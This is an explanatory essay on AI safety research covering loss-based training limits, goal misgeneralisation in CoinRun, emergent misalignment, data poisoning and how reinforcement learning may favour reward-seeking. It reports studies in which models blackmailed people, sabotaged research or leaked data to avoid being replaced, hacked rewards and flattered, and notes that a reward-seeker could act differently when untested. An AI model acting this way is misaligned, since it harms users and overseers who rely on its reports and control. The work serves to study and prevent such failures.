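*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies measure loss on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. A given loss doesn't correspond to a particular dangerous ability. Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, the E in the scaling law.

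In reply, Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but raises three objections to limits based on loss, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

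The evidence for the first objection is strong. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher loss, about 0.902, and scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The third objection is an untested prediction about how companies would react.

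Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, support even a simple version of the proposal, though they think other ways of slowing AI would be better. As an example of how a company could cheat, they describe a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives such text a probability of zero. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but others would be subtler. To catch those, auditors might need to read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to see whether it had hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues are less worried about comparing companies, because a third party could build a shared test set.

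Larsen and colleagues worry more about what would happen while the limit was in force. Companies would have reason to keep improving their methods without using them in large training runs. Someone could steal or leak the unused methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. The delay could still be worthwhile if the extra time mattered more than the faster progress afterwards. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods too. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a limit on loss would come too late.

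Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, so companies could soon reach any new limit with the current kind of model. But a system that learned as efficiently as a person might never reach the limit, because it could become very capable while its loss stayed high. People can do original research even though they predict the next word worse than language models do.

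Kaplan would combine several measurements, including a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These would apply to an efficient learner as well as to today's models, but developers can make them only after a system has begun to learn. If the system learned quickly, developers would have to test it often and pause training while they checked the results.

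## How systems behave in situations they were not trained on

Developers can't test a system in every situation it will meet after release. A system that learns from less data won't necessarily cope better with unfamiliar situations. Researchers usually measure sample efficiency on new cases of a familiar kind, such as new sentences that follow the same grammar. Behaviour under distribution shift depends on which rule the system learned, and several rules can fit the same training data equally well.

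When conditions change, a system may lose its skill, as a driver might on first meeting snow, or it may keep the skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call the second failure goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They think it might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable system can work effectively towards an outcome nobody wanted, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

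### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents can handle new levels. The character starts on the left, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They had learned something close to "go right", which fitted every training level just as "reach the coin" did.

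Measuring only how often an agent collected the coin would have partly hidden the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels collected the moved coin 59 per cent of the time. But a baseline agent collected it 55.5 per cent of the time, so most of the successes probably came from running into the coin on the way past.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games.

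| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line to reach | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

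In the game with the yellow line, nothing in the training levels showed whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent's choice depended on its prior. The agent usually followed colour. Young children relied mostly on shape in the tests with mixed pictures, so a child-like learner might well have gone to the red line. Neither choice is right unless someone has said what the line was for.

An agent earned rewards only for opening chests with keys, but keys were scarce in training, so picking one up always helped. When there were more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could never use.

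### How a few unusual levels can settle the matter

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner would choose between the two rules in CoinRun. It multiplies the odds the learner started with by a factor that reflects how well each rule predicted what happened:

new odds = old odds × P(result | go right) / P(result | reach the coin)

The odds here are of "go right" against "reach the coin". On an ordinary level, both rules predict a reward at the far right, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of "go right", they will still be 1,000 to 1 after 100,000 ordinary levels. By then it may play these levels perfectly, and testing it on more of them would reveal nothing wrong.

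Now suppose the coin is in the middle of a level and the reward arrives there. If the learner allows a 1 per cent chance of an odd result, "reach the coin" gave this result a probability of 0.99 and "go right" gave it 0.01. One such level cuts the odds from 1,000 to 1 to about 10 to 1. A second makes "reach the coin" about ten times as likely as "go right". The number of moved coins, k, that the learner needs before it favours the coin is given by:

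k > log(old odds) / log(99)

Even if the learner starts with odds of a million to one, four moved coins are enough.

Real networks need many more. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin moved in different shares of levels. Moving it in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and moving it in more helped further. In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2 per cent is 2,000. If an agent that runs right hits the coin by accident about 55 per cent of the time, only about 900 of those levels distinguish the two rules. A more efficient learner could probably manage with far fewer.

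*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else. Agents in mazes needed more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the top right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Sample efficiency therefore helps only if the data include cases where the rules disagree. Without such cases, an efficient learner could even be worse off. For example, a learner that already assumes platform games end on the right would master ordinary CoinRun levels from fewer examples than one with no such assumption, but it would need more levels with the coin placed elsewhere to correct its behavior.

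Developers also have to know what to vary. CoinRun's levels differed in layout and difficulty, which made the agents skilful, but the coin was always in the same place. Developers who expected the coin's position to change later could have varied it during training. Listing everything that might change is harder for a system that answers questions from millions of people.

### Using skills in unfamiliar settings

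Learners also need to combine familiar skills in new ways. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught 25 people instructions in an invented language, in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. The people then followed new combinations of these words correctly about 80 per cent of the time. A neural network did about as well after training on a long series of small languages that gave the same words different meanings. It couldn't memorise the words' meanings, so it had to learn how to combine them. But on another test it failed when the correct answers were longer than any it had trained on.

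As with the moved coins, the network learned the general rule because its training varied the relevant feature. Learning from less data did not by itself give it the skill. The practice languages gave it a prior for combining words, but that prior did not extend to longer sequences.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it, but has a less successful career than a student who practises for 100 hours. Forethought thinks weak generalisation and weak sample efficiency are probably connected, because both make AI poor at tasks with little data. It uses one term for both.

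That is reasonable for predicting which jobs AI will learn last, but it works less well for goals. The CoinRun agents trained on plenty of levels and still learned the wrong rule, so the problem was not a general shortage of data. Sutskever's comparison is also dated, at least for mathematics, given the proofs AI found in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games released in 2026, tests how quickly people and AI learn in unfamiliar settings. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its organisers, the ARC Prize Foundation, hoped it would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn by acting. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player has learned with something new. *Schema* (2026) gives the total as 135 games, 25 of them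 public. The organisers keep the rest private so that developers can't train on them.

The scoring compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number taken by people who are playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) squares the ratio for each completed level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. *VISTA* (2026) explains that unfinished levels score zero and that later levels count for more. A low average can therefore mean either that an AI explores inefficiently or that it never works out the game.

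In an early version of the test, more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games, most of them successfully. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system scored 12.58 per cent. That system was a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning, so its score is weak evidence of what the strongest general-purpose models could do by late 2026.

Part of the models' difficulty may come from interpreting images rather than from learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that on text versions of five of the public games, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level, while people needed 47. Some of the spatial puzzles could not be translated exactly into text, and people may find strings of characters harder to read than pictures. But the result fits the finding that much of the data gap for learning nouns comes from vision.

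The action count also leaves out reasoning, so a model can think at length before each move without losing points. People, for their part, arrive with years of experience of objects and games. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how well a learner uses new experience given everything it already knows. The test is also easier than real use in one way, because a player who has misunderstood the goal can't finish the level and so discovers the mistake. A CoinRun agent that ran past the coin after release would get no such signal.

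### How bad examples spread

A model's behaviour can also generalise in unexpected ways. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects and praised the idea of AI controlling people. On a chosen set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The same code did not have this effect when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a security class.

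Two rules fitted the original examples, "write flawed code" and "be an assistant that harms its users", much as two rules fitted the CoinRun levels. When the flawed code was for a class on security, writing it was harmless, so the second rule no longer explained the examples. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues cite a related explanation in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. On this explanation, a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and narrow training may select a harmful one that then shapes its behaviour everywhere.

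Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI saw the same spread after training a model to give bad medical advice. As expected, its scores on health tests fell by 0.30 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its score on general questions about its values and intentions also fell, by 0.46.

A very small amount of text can also introduce a narrow fault into a model. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to do this in every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the effect.

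Bayes' rule suggests that this happened because the fault appeared only in a situation that ordinary text did not contain, so ordinary text was as uninformative about the fault as a level with the coin on the right. If that is correct, a larger training set offers little protection unless it covers the same situation. A more efficient learner might learn such a fault from even fewer documents, although nobody has tested this.

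In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that filtering out the training examples that seemed to cause an unwanted behaviour often failed to remove it.

### Whether good examples spread too

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good conduct would also spread from some situations to others. They wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, in 12 fields, including law, health and engineering. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded good conduct in them. A second model had the same amount of training without the conversations.

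The model trained on good conduct did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people or teams had built separately. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and scores fell significantly on three.

In a stricter experiment, the training conversations were all about health, and the researchers tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 tests. One test measured reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. On a set of impossible programming problems, where the honest response is to admit failure, the model's score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

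The improvement came from what the researchers rewarded, not from the subject of the conversations. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests.

Good conduct also partly protected models against later bad training. The table shows how far two models' scores fell after the researchers trained them to give bad medical advice.

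| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about values and intentions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The bad advice still made the second model's medical answers worse, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first model had done no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of any kind of reinforcement learning might have made the second model's behaviour harder to change.

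Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiment with models that anyone can download. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their artificial conversations were not good enough to teach newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve. Good conduct can spread, but how far seems to depend on the model and the quality of the examples.

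### Teaching the reasons

If examples fit more than one rule, a developer can try to teach the intended rule directly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a toy example in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. Those preferences could come from liking affordable things or from liking American things.

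One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to American values. After both copies were trained on the same conversations, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The difference therefore came from the prior each copy had learned from its documents.

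Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The training conversations were short chats with no such scenes. The table shows how often two of Alibaba's open models behaved badly.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, per cent | Qwen3-32B, per cent |
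|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 68 | 54 |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents about the principles, then examples | 5 | 7 |

Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to reach the same result. But the documents contained 41 million tokens, or about 31 million words, more than an average child hears by age four. The method reduces the need for examples of good behaviour, which may be more expensive to produce, rather than the need for text overall. Qwen3 also did almost perfectly without the documents when it was trained on enough examples that included written reasoning.

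The content of the principles mattered too. Models that had learned only a list of rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12 per cent, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 per cent.

Anthropic has used similar methods on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations. They then tested each copy in invented scenarios and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

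| Training conversations | Tokens | Bad behaviour, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Scenarios like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15 |
| Scenarios like the test, with good actions and the reasons for them | About 30 million | 3 |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | 1 |

The advice conversations were the least like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet training on them matched the best result with a 28th of the text. It also led to better behaviour on a broader set of tests than training on scenarios like the original one. But when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its principles, bad behaviour rose to 19 per cent.

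Training a model on cases that resemble a test can make a problem look solved when it is not. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled a blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with broader methods.

These studies are the best evidence that a small amount of well-chosen data can improve behaviour under distribution shift. But all the models had already read trillions of words, including many discussions of right and wrong. A few million tokens may have been enough because the models were learning which of their existing ideas to apply. A learner that had read only 100 million words might have fewer such ideas. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and they do not expect these methods to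 stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

More varied training helped in CoinRun, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it helped Claude too. But it may encourage a different wrong goal, which is to seek the reward itself. A model with this goal works out what its grader will reward and does that, regardless of the task's purpose. Moving the coin can't rule this goal out, because the rule "do whatever earns the reward" fits every training level, wherever the coin is.

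Several groups have begun to describe mathematically how such traits spread during reinforcement learning. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small simulated agent learned to choose good actions. Some of the actions also had a second feature that had no effect on the reward. When the good actions tended to have this feature, it became more common anyway, and when they tended to lack it, it became rarer. For a small step of training, the change is roughly:

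change in trait ∝ covariance of trait and reward

A trait that no action displays has no covariance with the reward, so it can't spread, however useful it would be.

How a behaviour changes during reinforcement learning also depends on how common it was beforehand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts the change from this starting frequency and the behaviour's advantage under the reward. The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting frequency as the prior and the advantage as the evidence. A version for the reward itself, fitted to a single run, predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

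*Physics of RL* applies this way of thinking to reward-seeking. In its simplified model, an agent can approach each task either by thinking about the grader or by using a skill specific to that task. Practice on one task also helps somewhat on the others. If each other task contributes a fraction c of the benefit of practising the task itself, then with N tasks the agent learns faster by a factor of:

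1 + (N − 1) × c

Suppose that c is 0.1 for thinking about the grader and 0.01 for the specific skills. With one task, neither has an advantage. With 100 tasks, the agent learns to think about the grader 10.9 times as fast as it would from one task, but learns the specific skills only about twice as fast. In simulations, adding more kinds of task could make reward-seeking win even when it was very rare at the start.

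The result depends on the assumptions in *Physics of RL* that reward-seeking gives an advantage from the beginning and transfers between tasks at least as well as other skills do. *Physics of RL* also assumes that getting better at a task through reward-seeking does not help the agent get better at it through other skills, or the reverse, an assumption it calls unrealistic. One commenter objected that thinking about the grader may be useless without the skill a task requires, in which case the agent would do better to work on that skill. The same commenter noted that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore favour general strategies, though these strategies are not necessarily bad.

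Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, develops a fuller framework. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common and measures each in real training runs. It predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

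Experiments on real models have had mixed results. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, a well-documented open model, and found no such effect. Reward-seeking seems to be a possible but not inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

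A sample-efficient learner, which needs few examples, must rely on general strategies. If one of those strategies is working out what the examiner wants, the learner could do well on every test after very little training and still behave differently when it is not being tested.

### Whether child-like learning would bring child-like values

Byrnes thinks a machine could learn like a child without coming to care about people as most children do. In his account, the brain has a large learning system and a smaller set of inborn circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that determine what feels good or bad. Some of those circuits produce social drives, such as compassion and the wish for approval. A developer who copied only the learning system would get a machine that learns as efficiently as a child but lacks those drives.

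Byrnes expects that such a system would by default be ruthless, pursuing its goals competently with no concern for anyone. Raising it in a loving family would not be enough, because human social drives make a child respond to that upbringing. He therefore wants researchers to figure out how these drives work before anyone builds such a system.

People's values differ partly for inborn reasons, and some people raised in kind families show little concern for others, so experience can't be the whole explanation. But the circuits that Byrnes describes haven't been identified in enough detail for anyone to copy them. Sutskever raised the same puzzle in his interview with Patel. The genome could easily make the smell of food rewarding, but it is much harder to see how it could specify a wish to be well thought of, because no sense organ detects other people's good opinion.

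Language models complicate Byrnes's argument. They have no inborn social drives, yet they often behave like considerate people, because they learned to imitate human writing and developers then reinforced the better behavior. Byrnes's warning applies mainly to a learner driven by rewards instead of imitation. If developers switched to such a learner to save data, they would lose much of the good behavior that comes from imitation, along with some bad influences. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's blackmail came partly from stories about dangerous AI in its pretraining text, and found that stories about well-behaved AI reduced it. A training set of 100 million words could leave out stories about dangerous AI altogether.

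Human values are also an imperfect example of a well-learned goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution selected people for having descendants, but people mostly care about things that used to lead to descendants, such as food and love. Those things now lead to descendants less reliably, and people with plenty of food and reliable contraception often choose to have few children or none. Relative to what evolution selected for, this is goal misgeneralisation, and it happened even though people learn efficiently.

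Parents and teachers also supervise children for about 18 years, rather than relying on values alone. They extend children's freedom in steps, from the home to school, the street and eventually driving. At each step the child meets a moderate distribution shift while an adult is near enough to correct mistakes. Once grown, they live under laws and among people of similar ability who can resist them.

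Approval has its own limits as a teacher. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population of copies of an AI agent that people keep or discard depending on what the copies do. Suppose that all the copies face the same situation, that a share f of them takes one action and the rest take another, and that people reward the first action with probability p. If only the rewarded copies survive to multiply, the population's long-run growth depends on:

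p × log(f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

The population grows fastest when f, how often it shows a behavior, equals p, how often people reward that behavior. If people mistakenly reward flattery in one case out of ten, the fastest-growing population will flatter in a tenth of cases. Selection by approval therefore reproduces whatever people reward, including their mistakes. The model also assumes that the environment stays the same, so it gives no assurance about behavior after a distribution shift.

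A data-efficient machine could get a childhood's worth of experience in much less than 18 years, and a developer could release thousands of copies on the day it finished. A child who has learned the wrong lesson affects a few people before someone notices. If the machine had learned a wrong lesson, every copy would have learned it too, and the copies could all at once meet the first situation that exposes it.
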